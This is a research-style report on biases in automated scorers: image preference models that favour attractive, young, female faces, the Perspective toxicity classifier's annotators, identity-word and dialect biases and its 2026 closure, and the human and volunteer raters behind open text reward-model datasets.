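Attractiveness mattered more to people told to rank by aesthetic preference than to those told to rank by fidelity (p = 0.028). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test counted only differences in the predicted direction. Allowing for either direction would give a p-value of about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers had a good reason to predict the direction, but the groups were small, each with only about half of the 47 participants.

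The wording of the instruction also seems to have little effect. In the simulation with attractive generated faces, those faces would win about 68% of the time under the aesthetic instruction and 66% under the fidelity instruction. The gap in the other simulation is about four percentage points. Asking for fidelity may therefore reduce the bias slightly, but most of it remains.

In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016), 95 women rated faces and abstract artworks, and half of them had to judge by other people's taste instead of their own. This instruction affected face ratings more than artwork ratings.

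Mannering and colleagues also suggest giving raters a time limit or asking them about several qualities separately. Participants who spent longer on the survey showed less bias, but this trend wasn't statistically significant. ImageReward's annotators described and rated each image before ranking it, which may have slowed them down and drawn their attention to quality.

### Which scorers share the preference

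To test the scorers, the researchers took 100 photographs from CelebA-HQ, a dataset with labels for 40 attributes, such as "Young", "Wearing Hat" and "Attractive". They edited each photograph four times per attribute, by random amounts, using a Diffusion Autoencoder, a model that can strengthen or weaken one feature of a face. This gave 16,000 images. They calculated how closely each scorer's output followed the strength of the edit.

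The scorers included MPS, another preference model. According to Ma and colleagues, its developers fine-tuned CLIP and collected 918,000 choices between images.

| Scorer | Backbone | Most strongly correlated attribute | Correlation for "Attractive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | CLIP | Attractive | 0.68 |
| PickScore | CLIP | Attractive | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | Attractive | 0.52 |
| MPS | CLIP | Attractive | 0.49 |
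| ImageReward | BLIP | Narrow Eyes (−0.39) | 0.30 |
| LAION predictor | CLIP | Blond Hair (0.37) | Outside the top five, so at most 0.31 |
| CLIP | None | Heavy Makeup (−0.33) | Outside the top five, so at most 0.27 |

The preference for attractive faces is more likely to come from the preference data than from CLIP. If CLIP were the source, CLIP itself and the LAION predictor should show it too, and HPSv3, which has a different backbone, need not, but the results are closer to the opposite. HPSv2.1, PickScore, HPSv3 and MPS were all trained on people's choices between images.

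CLIP may still be necessary for the bias in some of these scorers. A preference model can reward attractiveness only if its backbone detects it, and preference training may then determine how much it affects the score. The comparison is also imperfect because PickScore and HPS v2 started from open versions of CLIP, while Mannering and colleagues cite OpenAI's original as their control. They also didn't test Qwen2-VL without preference training. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025) describes a suitable method for that test, which is to show multimodal language models the same faces with and without a beauty filter.

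The scorers also don't divide neatly into those with preference training and those without. ImageReward's correlation of 0.30 is low enough that the LAION predictor's could match it. The LAION predictor also learned from human ratings, although mostly of photographs entered in contests.

The attributes that the LAION predictor favours may follow a pattern, though Mannering and colleagues see none. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) groups the attributes by how often they occur together. Blond hair, a pointy nose, earrings and arched eyebrows, which all raise the predictor's score, fall into the same group as lipstick and heavy makeup. A moustache, which lowers the score, falls into the group that contains "Male". So the predictor probably favours feminine-looking faces, which Taylor and colleagues' caption counts had left open.

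Editing one attribute can change others or make the image look better, so Mannering and colleagues also scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, whose training data include high-quality photographs. Its scores correlated at 0.35 with attractiveness labels in both CelebA-HQ and SCUT-FBP5500, a dataset of faces with beauty ratings. The researchers then predicted HPSv3's scores from all the CelebA-HQ attributes at once, raising a penalty that removed the less useful attributes from the model. The last two to drop out were "Wearing Hat", at a penalty of 0.25, and "Attractive", at 0.63.

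The strength of the bias also depends on the caption. Most of these tests used "a photo of a face" for every image. Detailed captions from a language model generally reduced the correlation between score and attractiveness, and for ImageReward they removed it. Developers who score faces against short, vague prompts may therefore see more of this bias.

The 47 participants weren't the people whose choices trained these models, so the evidence doesn't yet show that the scorers got this bias from their raters. Pick-a-Pic's choices are public, so a researcher could check whether the more attractive face usually won, then retrain PickScore without the pairs where it did. If PickScore's preference for attractive faces disappeared, that would be much stronger evidence that the raters' choices caused it.

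### What optimization does to generated faces

To measure attractiveness in generated images, Mannering and colleagues trained a predictor on labels from SCUT-FBP5500 and CelebA, the larger collection behind CelebA-HQ. The predictor scores each face from 0 to 1. It matched 81% of CelebA's yes-or-no labels, whereas always answering "attractive" would match about 51%.

They first trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise its HPSv2.1 score, and a small generator of celebrity faces to raise its PickScore. After each of three rounds of training, they generated 5,000 images. Average predicted attractiveness trended upwards for both generators, and the faces became younger and more often female. The training also improved quality by removing visible flaws from some of the images.

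The other experiment used noise optimization to raise the HPSv2.1 score of images generated from the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". After 20 steps on 5,000 images from the generator PixArt-α, average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87, even though HPSv2.1 scores images against the prompt and optimizing for it should, if anything, keep the face unattractive. The HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, so the images had improved by that measure.

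Attractiveness rose less with SDXL-Turbo, from 0.49 to 0.69, but its images had barely matched the prompt to begin with. In a smaller test with PixArt-α, attractiveness increased whether the prompt was for an unattractive face, an attractive one or just a face.

This is good evidence that optimizing for HPSv2.1 can override what a user asked for. It is consistent with the instructions given to HPS v2's contractors, who in many cases had to put an image's appearance ahead of its match to the prompt. But the same result could occur if the scorer had learned its preference some other way.

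### Who decided which faces are attractive

The participants in the ranking study rated attractiveness themselves. The later experiments use labels from CelebA and SCUT-FBP5500, so they depend on the taste of the people who labelled those faces.

CelebA's creators said only that a professional labelling company had labelled the images. *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017) reports, based on emails with Ziwei Liu, one of the creators, that the labellers were 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30 from mainland China, who worked over three months. *Fairness GAN* (2018) repeats this description but cites the earlier paper, so it doesn't confirm it independently.

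The 2017 paper also estimates that each person labelled about 70 images an hour, which seems far too high. Fifty people sharing 202,599 images would each label about 4,050, or fewer than six an hour over 90 eight-hour days. The estimate could be right only if about 12 people labelled each image.

For SCUT-FBP5500, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2018) had 60 volunteers aged 18 to 27 rate 5,500 faces (4,000 Asian and 1,500 white) from 1 to 5, and treated each face's average rating as the correct answer. The researchers don't give the volunteers' nationality, but they worked at a university in Guangzhou and refer to "Asian labelers". So both sets of labels seem to come mainly from young people in China.

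Other people might well have chosen different labels. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), Wu, Bezold and colleagues had two new annotators label 1,000 CelebA images, and the two annotators disagreed about "Attractive" on 377. The original labels are more consistent, conflicting for only 482 of 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces. This may be because CelebA's labellers shared a standard, or because the same person labelled both copies.

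Tastes overlap across cultures. In *Cross-Cultural Agreement in Facial Attractiveness Preferences* (2014), African and Scottish observers' ratings correlated at 0.62, but they agreed more about Scottish faces (0.75) than about African ones (0.49). The labels probably reflect some of what people elsewhere find attractive, but how much may depend on whose faces are being rated.

Shared local taste is unlikely to explain the scorers' results. If it did, HPS v2 and ImageReward, whose annotators probably also worked in China, should follow CelebA's labels more closely than PickScore, whose raters came from international social media. HPSv2.1 has the highest correlation, but PickScore is close behind and ImageReward has the lowest of the five preference models.

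CelebA's "Attractive" label partly measures youth and femininity. Park and He estimate that among people whose photographs best fit the group with youth, makeup and jewellery, women have a 75% chance of being labelled "Attractive" and men 28%. In the group with grey hair, baldness and a double chin, the chances are 6% for women and 10% for men. PickScore's next strongest correlation after "Attractive" was with "Young", at 0.56. A generator could raise the predicted attractiveness of its images partly by replacing older people and men with young women, so the rise from 0.15 to 0.87 doesn't measure beauty alone.

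Gulati and colleagues' participants also rated younger and female faces as more attractive, so this bias isn't unique to CelebA's labellers. CelebA is also limited because it uses celebrities, so even the faces labelled unattractive belong to people whose work involves being photographed.

### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues propose a correction for prompts that don't mention attractiveness:

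Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

Here S is the original score, A is the predicted attractiveness and Ŝ is the adjusted score. They choose the constants β₀ and β₁ to minimize

loss = ‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ I(A; Ŝ)

The first term keeps the adjusted scores close to the originals. I(A; Ŝ) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing a face's attractiveness helps predict its adjusted score, and is zero if it doesn't help at all. A larger λ removes more of the bias but changes the scores more.

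If β₀ is −2 and β₁ is 1, the score of an attractive face with A = 0.9 drops from 10 to 9.2, and the score of a plainer face with A = 0.1 rises from 9 to 9.8, so the plainer face now scores higher.

The researchers fitted the constants on 1,000 images from a generator and tested them on another 9,000. For HPSv3's scores of Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, the correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across four scorers and five generators, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it.

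Even at the highest of the original correlations, attractiveness accounts for only about 12% of the variation in scores. For images from FLUX.2, a newer generator, it accounts for less than 4% with each of the four scorers. The bias is therefore fairly weak in ordinary use, although the experiment with PixArt-α shows that strong optimization can still exploit it.

The correction carries over the predictor's own biases. If well-drawn faces also look more attractive, the correction will penalize good drawing too. Mannering and colleagues didn't check whether the adjusted scores match people's judgments of quality, or train a generator on them. They also fitted separate constants for each generator, which is fine for choosing among one generator's pictures. A leaderboard would need the same constants for every generator, because a different β₁ would raise or lower the scores of all one generator's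 pictures regardless of their quality.

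## Perspective and other toxicity classifiers: crowd workers reading online comments

Toxicity scorers for text spread much as the image scorers did. In 2017 Jigsaw, a unit of Google, released Perspective, a free online service that scores how toxic a comment is, to help news sites and forums moderate discussions. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). AI developers later began to use it on language models. Of the 223 papers that Hartmann and colleagues sorted by how they used Perspective, 90 used it to evaluate language models or filter training data. Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026.

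### What a toxicity score estimates

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make people leave a discussion". People disagree about which comments fit this description, so developers train a toxicity scorer to predict how raters would vote.

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, worked out the method on a related task, detecting personal attacks on Wikipedia, and Perspective grew partly out of that project. At least ten people labelled each comment. The researchers then tried two training targets: the majority's verdict, and the share of raters who saw an attack. If seven of ten raters saw an attack, the first target is 1 and the second is 0.7. In both cases, training minimizes

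loss = −[ q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p) ]

Here q is the target and p is the model's score. When q is 0.7, the loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.61 at p = 0.7 and 0.76 at p = 0.9, so the model does best by predicting the share of raters who saw an attack. A model trained on majority verdicts instead learns the probability that most raters would see an attack.

Training on the share of raters who saw an attack worked better than training on the majority's verdict. The best model trained on shares had a rank correlation of 0.68 with those shares, compared with 0.59 for the same type of model trained on majority verdicts. It was also slightly better at predicting the majority's verdict. But not every public copy of the data includes the shares. In one widely used release of Wikipedia comments, each label is a 0 or 1 for the majority's view, according to TensorFlow's description.

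The numbers that Perspective returns need more care. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalized them to a collection in which half the comments are toxic, while on real sites far fewer are. In Civil Comments, a large archive of comments on news articles, 8% are toxic. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of being toxic in an evenly split collection, the odds in an archive like that one are

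(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.08 / 0.92) ≈ 0.20

which is a probability of about 17%. Researchers often use 0.7 as the cut-off for calling text toxic, but on such a site a comment with exactly that score would probably be harmless. This matters less to a moderator who simply reads the highest-scoring comments first, because rescaling doesn't change their order.

Perspective also uses only the first 501 characters of a comment and scores it without the surrounding conversation, so an insult gets the same score between friends as between strangers. Jigsaw's *Research* page summarizes a study in which including the previous comment changed some raters' judgments but didn't make classifiers more accurate.

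### The commenters and the raters

The Wikipedia comments come from talk pages, where editors discuss articles and each other's work. In a random sample of 37,611 comments, raters found attacks in only 0.9%, too few to train a classifier well. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, and 16.9% of these contained an attack. So about two-thirds of the data depends on earlier decisions about whom to block.

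The raters were workers on the crowdsourcing platform Crowdflower. About 4,000 of them labelled one set of comments for personal attacks, averaging nearly 290 comments each. They had to answer 70% of the test questions correctly, which excluded only about the worst 2%. This screening was much looser than ImageReward's, so it probably removed few people for having unusual standards. Agreement among the remaining workers was 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Jigsaw reports that 5,000 workers rated a second set of about 160,000 Wikipedia comments for toxicity.

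The choice of question may have hidden some disagreement. Wulczyn and colleagues tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. This is sensible if people misunderstood the other wordings, but it also favours a question on which people's standards differ least.

*Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) reproduces the question that crowd workers answered for the toxicity data. Its five options run from "very toxic" to "very healthy contribution", and "toxic" is defined as "somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion". Jigsaw's public definition refers to "people" instead of "you". Someone who shrugs off insults but expects other people to leave would rate an insulting comment differently under the two definitions.

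Of the workers behind the toxicity labels, 55.6% gave their gender as male and 28.6% as female, and the rest chose another option or didn't answer. Robert Munro (2017), who worked at Crowdflower, repeats a critic's observation that 65% were men, which is roughly the share among workers who answered male or female. The same critic noted that the workers were disproportionately non-native speakers of English. For the personal-attack data, Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (*Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, 2020) had information on the gender, age, education and first language of 2,190 of the 4,053 workers, but not on their country or ethnicity.

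Civil Comments was a commenting platform that closed in 2017. Its archive holds comments written between 2015 and 2017 on independent English-language news sites (*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, 2023). Jigsaw paid for new labels to test for bias. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes 1.8 million comments with toxicity labels, of which 450,000 also have labels for the groups they mention. Most comments in that smaller set had up to ten raters, whom the paper describes only as crowd raters.

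These releases also supplied the judgments in Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective. Its developers trained it on data from three contests that Jigsaw ran on the website Kaggle. The first contest used Wikipedia comments and the second used Civil Comments. In the third, contestants had to build a multilingual model from the data of the first two. Detoxify covers seven languages, but much of what it learned about toxicity comes from English comments.

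Less is known about Perspective's own training data. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw trained Perspective on 38 million records in 18 languages and did not document who the annotators were. Even if Jigsaw used every comment in the public datasets, they would make up less than 6% of those records. The published facts about Crowdflower's workers are therefore a better guide to Detoxify than to the current version of Perspective.

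### Identity words

Toxicity scorers can rate a sentence as abusive because it names a group. In 2018 Dixon and other researchers at Jigsaw reported that Perspective gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Borkan and colleagues, also at Jigsaw, later compared the first version of Perspective's toxicity model with the sixth, in which Jigsaw had tried to reduce this bias.

They filled in templates with 50 identity terms to make 77,000 simple sentences, half clearly toxic and half clearly harmless. The table gives the chance that a random harmless sentence with a given term scores lower than a random toxic sentence without it. A perfect scorer would get 100%, and random guessing would get 50%.

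| Term in the harmless sentence | First version | Sixth version |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 43% | 91% |
| gay | 57% | 84% |
| lesbian | 67% | 98% |
| transgender | 93% | 99% |
| heterosexual | 96% | 100% |
| european | 100% | 100% |

With the first version, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" got a higher score than a toxic sentence about someone else more often than not.

This skew probably came more from the choice of comments than from the raters. In Civil Comments, 28% of the comments that mention homosexuality are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Even if raters labelled every comment fairly, a scorer trained on such data could learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. The earlier Jigsaw study found that similar imbalances in Perspective's training data were a major source of the skew.

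Jigsaw's remedy was to add harmless comments containing the affected words to the training data, mainly short comments, where the imbalance was greatest. On real comments of under 100 characters, the sixth version did better for most groups. The groups for which it did no better, such as Black and Asian people, were ones for which Jigsaw had added no comments. The two versions may differ in other ways, but this pattern is hard to explain if biased raters were the main cause.

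The remedy made much less difference when Borkan and colleagues tested the two versions on real comments of all lengths. Harmless comments about frequently attacked groups still tended to score too high.

### Dialect, politics and the identity of raters

Perspective also tends to give higher scores to comments in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) attributes this finding to a 2019 study led by Maarten Sap. The 2022 paper also cites a study in which harmless tweets by drag queens were more likely to get high scores than tweets by known white supremacists. A scorer that relies on individual words could make both mistakes, because it can't tell whether a speaker means a word as an insult.

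Raters may also contribute to the dialect skew. Researchers in the 2019 study prompted some annotators to think about a writer's dialect and race, and the results suggested that different understandings of the same words could lead to racial bias in classifiers. Expert raters don't necessarily avoid the problem. In an example Goyal and colleagues describe, a classifier trained on experts' labels flagged tweets as sexist nearly twice as often when they used language associated with Black Americans as when they used language associated with white Americans.

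For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied how raters' beliefs relate to their ratings. They asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were, and to answer questions about politics, race and language. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate posts expressing prejudice against Black people as much less racist (a correlation of −0.57). They tended to rate posts in African American English as slightly more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

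In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which also contained swear words. Conservatives rated the posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. In the first study, though, Black and white participants didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found this dialect. Recruiting more Black raters might therefore do less to fix the skew than many people expect.

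Sap and colleagues then checked whose ratings Perspective's scores resembled. For the anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with ratings from people high on the racist-beliefs scale and at 0.17 with ratings from people low on it. This is weak evidence that Perspective's scores reflect the first group's views. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056), the researchers made many such comparisons, and the participants were rating racism, which a toxicity score isn't meant to measure. Sap and colleagues call it a pilot study.

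Another way to measure raters' influence is to have different groups rate the same comments. Goyal and colleagues recruited three groups of Americans aged 18 to 35: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and people who were neither. Five people from each group rated each of 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, producing 382,500 annotations.

The average differences were small. The third group's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ group, so if the LGBTQ group gave that rating 10% of the time, the third group would do so about 9.6% of the time. The third group's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly from the African American group's. The largest gap was on threats, where the third group's odds were 0.714 times those of the African American group. If the African American group gave that rating 10% of the time, the third group would do so about 7.4% of the time.

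Averages can hide disagreements in both directions. On about 12% of the comments, the mean toxicity rating of the African American or LGBTQ group differed from the third group's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Goyal and colleagues argue that identity matters most when a comment mentions the group, because 71% of the comments with this much disagreement mentioned it, compared with about 50% of those with none. But they chose two-thirds of all the comments for mentioning one of the two groups, so 71% is barely above the share in the whole sample.

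Any two sets of five people would also disagree to some extent, so the study would have needed two separate sets of raters from the same group to show how much of the 12% comes from identity. But the recruiting company chose the candidates whose answers to test questions best matched the researchers' own, which may have made real differences look smaller, as with ImageReward's annotators.

A few experiments trained classifiers on different groups' labels. Binns and colleagues used labels from men and women who had rated the same Wikipedia comments. Classifiers trained on men's labels caught 46% of the comments that men found toxic and 42% of those that women did. For classifiers trained on women's labels, the figures were 47% and 43%. Switching between men's and women's training labels changed each figure by only one percentage point, and both kinds of classifier matched men's judgments better.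 Women agreed with one another less than men did, which may have made their judgments harder to predict.

Al Kuwatly and colleagues also found no significant effect of gender, but they found significant effects of first language, age and education. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks a classifier finds with the share of its flagged comments that are attacks. Tested on labels from a mixed group, classifiers trained on native English speakers' labels scored 0.816, compared with 0.764 for those trained on non-native speakers' labels.

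The classifiers trained on native speakers' labels predicted even the non-native speakers' labels better than the classifiers trained on non-native speakers' labels did (0.818 compared with 0.786), so the scorers weren't simply copying their own raters' preferences. Al Kuwatly and colleagues suggest that non-native speakers missed some attacks. That seems plausible, and it would mean that raters' command of the language affected the labels more than cultural differences in what counts as an attack. The classifiers learned from only about 2,000 comments, so the difference might shrink with more data.

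### Beyond American English

For *NLPositionality* (2023), Santy, Liang and colleagues gathered 16,299 ratings from 1,096 volunteers in 87 countries, who judged either how acceptable everyday behaviour was or whether posts were hateful. The researchers compared these ratings with the labels in existing datasets and the output of several models, including Perspective. Overall, the datasets and models agreed most with white, college-educated young people from English-speaking countries.

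The study probably overstates these gaps. People who had lived longest in English-speaking countries supplied about 4,000 ratings of the 300 possibly hateful posts, or around 13 per post. People from Latin America supplied 65 in total. An average of 13 ratings varies much less by chance than a single rating, and chance variation lowers a correlation. People from English-speaking countries would therefore appear to agree more with the models even if people everywhere held the same views. A fair comparison would use the same number of ratings from each region.

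Tests of the scores themselves avoid this problem. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. They also cite a 2025 study in which German text scored higher than comparable text in other languages. A platform that used one cut-off for every language would remove too little abuse in Hindi and too much ordinary German text.

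These errors may come from words missing from the training data, from the local raters' standards, or from the way Jigsaw adjusted the scores for each language. An outsider can't tell which, because Jigsaw hasn't documented the annotators or their instructions. Missing words would be fairly easy to add, but if raters' standards differ, Jigsaw would have to decide whose to use.

### How toxicity scores shaped language models

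In an interview for Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product at Jigsaw, said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to evaluate the toxicity of their models' output and to reduce harmful training data. The standard test at the time was RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of half-finished sentences. A model completes each sentence, and Perspective scores the result.

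Developers can filter training text by dropping passages with toxicity scores above a cut-off. Hartmann and colleagues report that Google and DeepMind did this with Perspective, and that the AI company Cohere used a related method. Researchers also used the scores as labels in style-control methods, which teach a generator which text to imitate and which to avoid. A developer can also base a reward on the score, training the generator to keep it low.

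A skewed filter can leave a dialect's share of the data almost unchanged. Suppose that 2% of the text is in African American English, and that a filter wrongly drops 10% of it but only 5% of everything else. The dialect's share falls from 2% to 1.9%. The damage could still be serious if the dropped passages share a feature, such as a reclaimed slur or a discussion of gay life, because the training data may then contain hardly any harmless examples of it.

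Two teams measured such side effects in 2021, one led by Johannes Welbl at DeepMind and the other by Albert Xu. Both reduced language models' toxicity scores and then tested how well the models predicted different kinds of text. In both studies, the models became worse at predicting text by or about minority groups, which also makes them worse at understanding and continuing it.

Those experiments used an earlier generation of language models. Current models learn from far more text and get extensive further training, which could undo some of the damage or add to it. Hartmann and colleagues still rely on the 2021 work when they warn that filtering leaves models worse at understanding these communities. The warning is reasonable, but the 2021 results don't show how large the effect is in a model from 2026.

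Testing a model with the same scorer that filtered its training data can hide the scorer's errors. If Perspective rates harmless text in African American English as too toxic, a model that never produces this dialect will get a better result than one that uses it well. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the tool that evaluates a model should be independent of the one that filtered its data. That would help, although separate scorers trained on Jigsaw's public data would probably share many errors.

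### Is a biased filter better than none?

A developer might accept all this and still use the filter, because abuse also does harm. Wulczyn and colleagues cite a survey by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, in which 54% of people who had experienced harassment on one of its projects said they took part less as a result. The groups whose harmless comments get high scores are often the ones people attack most, so they may also gain the most from a filter. Perspective also beat the models that academic researchers had built in realistic tests, according to Hartmann and colleagues, although it detected hate speech very poorly.

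This is a good argument for helping moderators find abuse, because a moderator can read a harmless comment that Perspective flags and leave it up. The argument is weaker for filtering training data, where usually nobody reads what the filter removes. The Wikimedia survey also concerns harassment by people, so it doesn't measure how much harm a filtered language model avoids. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare the abuse a filter prevents with what the affected groups lose, using those groups' own judgments of both.

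Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective also often misses hate against the marginalized groups it is supposed to protect, especially implicit hate with no obvious slur. A filter can therefore drop a gay man's account of his own life and keep a politely worded attack on him. If both errors are common, these groups may gain little from the filter.

Developers can also reduce a filter's bias. Vasserman warned in 2023 that removing too much text about frequently harassed groups can leave a model unable to talk about them, and said that Jigsaw had added harmless examples to Perspective's training data for this reason. Developers can also raise the cut-off for text that mentions these groups, or have people check a sample of what the filter removes. The case for using a biased filter is strongest when such repairs are impractical, but Jigsaw was able to add harmless examples before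 2019.

### Unannounced updates and the closure

Perspective's scores for the same text changed over time because Jigsaw kept retraining the model. It had good reasons to, since slurs and slang change, and retraining was also how it reduced identity-word bias. In 2019, Borkan and colleagues could still compare numbered versions. But according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw later retrained the model without publishing a list of changes or letting users keep an old version. It announced updates only in a discussion group, and said it couldn't announce all of them there.

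In 2023 a team led by Luiza Pozzobon rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts with a newer version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts no longer counted as toxic and only 232 newly did, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark. A researcher comparing new results with older published ones could easily have credited a detoxification method with an improvement that came from the Perspective update. *Debiasing should be Good and Bad* (2023) warns that, for this reason, its results are only a snapshot.

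Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw won't help users move to another service. After 31 December, nobody outside the company will be able to check an old score or apply the same scale to new text.

To preserve some of the record, Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million passages from 77 datasets, which will let researchers compare new scorers with Perspective on those passages. They also asked Jigsaw to publish the models and the annotation guidelines. As a precedent, they cited Meta's decision in 2022 to hand its testing platform Dynabench to the non-profit MLCommons instead of closing it.

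Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should build and govern toxicity classifiers themselves, with fixed versions, published information about annotators and funding from several institutions. Perspective's closure is a strong reason to want fixed versions and downloadable models. But a research consortium might not have paid to serve hundreds of millions of requests a day, and Hartmann and colleagues admit that there is not yet a lasting way to fund such a tool. They also note that Perspective may look worse than its commercial rivals partly because Jigsaw published more about its failures.

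### Whose judgments the replacements carry

No single tool has taken Perspective's place. The table sets out the main candidates that Hartmann and colleagues discuss.

| Replacement | Who defines what counts as harmful | Can a user keep one version? |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Jigsaw, through the labels in its contests | Yes, by keeping the downloaded model |
| OpenAI's moderation service | OpenAI, through 13 fixed categories | Not with the default name, which always points to the latest model |
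| Llama Guard (Meta) and ShieldGemma (Google) | Whoever writes the policy in the prompt | Yes, but they must also keep the prompt |

Detoxify's scores reflect the judgments of the crowd workers who labelled comments from Wikipedia and Civil Comments for Jigsaw. A developer who switches to it from Perspective gains a stable scorer but keeps much of what critics disliked about Perspective. According to its documentation, Detoxify tends to score swearing as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent, and it may be biased against vulnerable minorities.

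Using OpenAI's service avoids Jigsaw's definition of toxicity but again makes researchers depend on one company. The service is free, as Perspective was, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, so studies that use it could become impossible to repeat, as many that used Perspective have.

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that check text against a written policy. A forum for gay men could state in its policy that members may use reclaimed slurs among themselves, which a single toxicity score doesn't allow for. The person who writes the policy, rather than Jigsaw, then defines what counts as toxic. Other people's judgments still affect the result, because a phrase such as "demeaning language" needs interpreting, and the model learned to interpret it from its training data.

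Such learned judgments can match some people's views better than others'. In 2023, Santy and colleagues asked GPT-4, now an older model, how acceptable various everyday behaviours were. The correlation between its answers and people's was 0.74 both for English-speaking countries and for what the researchers call Confucian countries, but only 0.47 both for Latin America and for African and Islamic countries. The two groups with the lower correlation supplied few ratings, so chance may explain part of the gap, and newer models may do better.

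Hartmann and colleagues recommend collecting new human labels where possible, and fully disclosing the settings and prompts when a language model acts as the judge. A developer could ask members of the affected communities to label a few hundred passages, then check each candidate scorer against those labels. This test set can be much smaller than a training set, so it is a fairly inexpensive way to find out whether a replacement scorer still scores a dialect or a group's name as abusive.

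## Open reward models for text: contractors, volunteers and other AI models

Developers can download text reward models, which rate the overall quality of an answer with a single number, whereas toxicity classifiers detect only one fault. They use these models for training, selecting and filtering, as they do with image scorers. They need them most when no simple rule can check the answer, such as when judging whether a story is engaging rather than whether code runs.

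Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, counted 166 reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench, which tests how often a model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Of the top 20, 16 either built on earlier reward models from the same company, Skywork AI, or used very similar training data. A few public datasets therefore influence most of the leading models on that list.

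### The people behind the public comparisons

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the first general-purpose sets of comparisons, which Anthropic published that year. Crowd workers chatted with a language model that offered two replies at each turn. For one dataset, of about 118,000 comparisons, they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For a second, of about 44,000, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply.

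Most of the data came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic recruited mainly people based in the United States, because data from an international pool seemed considerably worse. At first, roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers judged these workers by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. They largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the workers and the researchers agreed only about 63% of the time.

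The workers weren't expected to check facts, and they often preferred replies containing links that didn't work. Similarly, the reward models scored a detailed but subtly wrong account of American elections much higher than a reply that admitted ignorance. The workers' habits may explain this. Another possible explanation is that the researchers wrote both replies, whereas the reward models had been trained only on text written by language models.

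The OpenAssistant project relied on volunteers instead. More than 13,500 people wrote prompts, played the part of the assistant, and ranked one another's replies (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). Christoph Schuhmann, who built the LAION predictor, was one of the researchers. The 161,443 messages cover 35 languages, but most are in English or Spanish. Spanish is so common because prominent figures in the Spanish machine-learning community publicized the project.

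A small number of very active users contributed much of the data. The project surveyed its volunteers through an announcement on Discord and received 270 answers, equal to about 2% of the volunteers. Most respondents were men, but their education and knowledge of AI varied widely. People who follow a project's Discord channel are probably more active than other volunteers, so the survey may describe the people who supplied most of the data better than it describes the average volunteer.

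OpenAssistant also gave volunteers points and ranked them on leaderboards. Volunteers earned more points for a reply if others ranked it highly, and could lose points if others voted it down. This discouraged spam but also gave people a reason to write what the other volunteers already liked.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer series uses paid annotators and much stricter checks. The third version, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), used more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, hired through the companies Scale AI and Translated. They judged 40,476 pairs of answers. Annotators for science questions needed a relevant degree, and those for code needed experience as software engineers.

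| Type of task | Share of pairs | Where the most annotators were |
|---|---|---|
| General | 46.0% | United States 57.3%, United Kingdom 16.9%, Canada 10.8% |
| Science and mathematics | 12.2% | United States 58.9%, United Kingdom 17.0%, Canada 10.2% |
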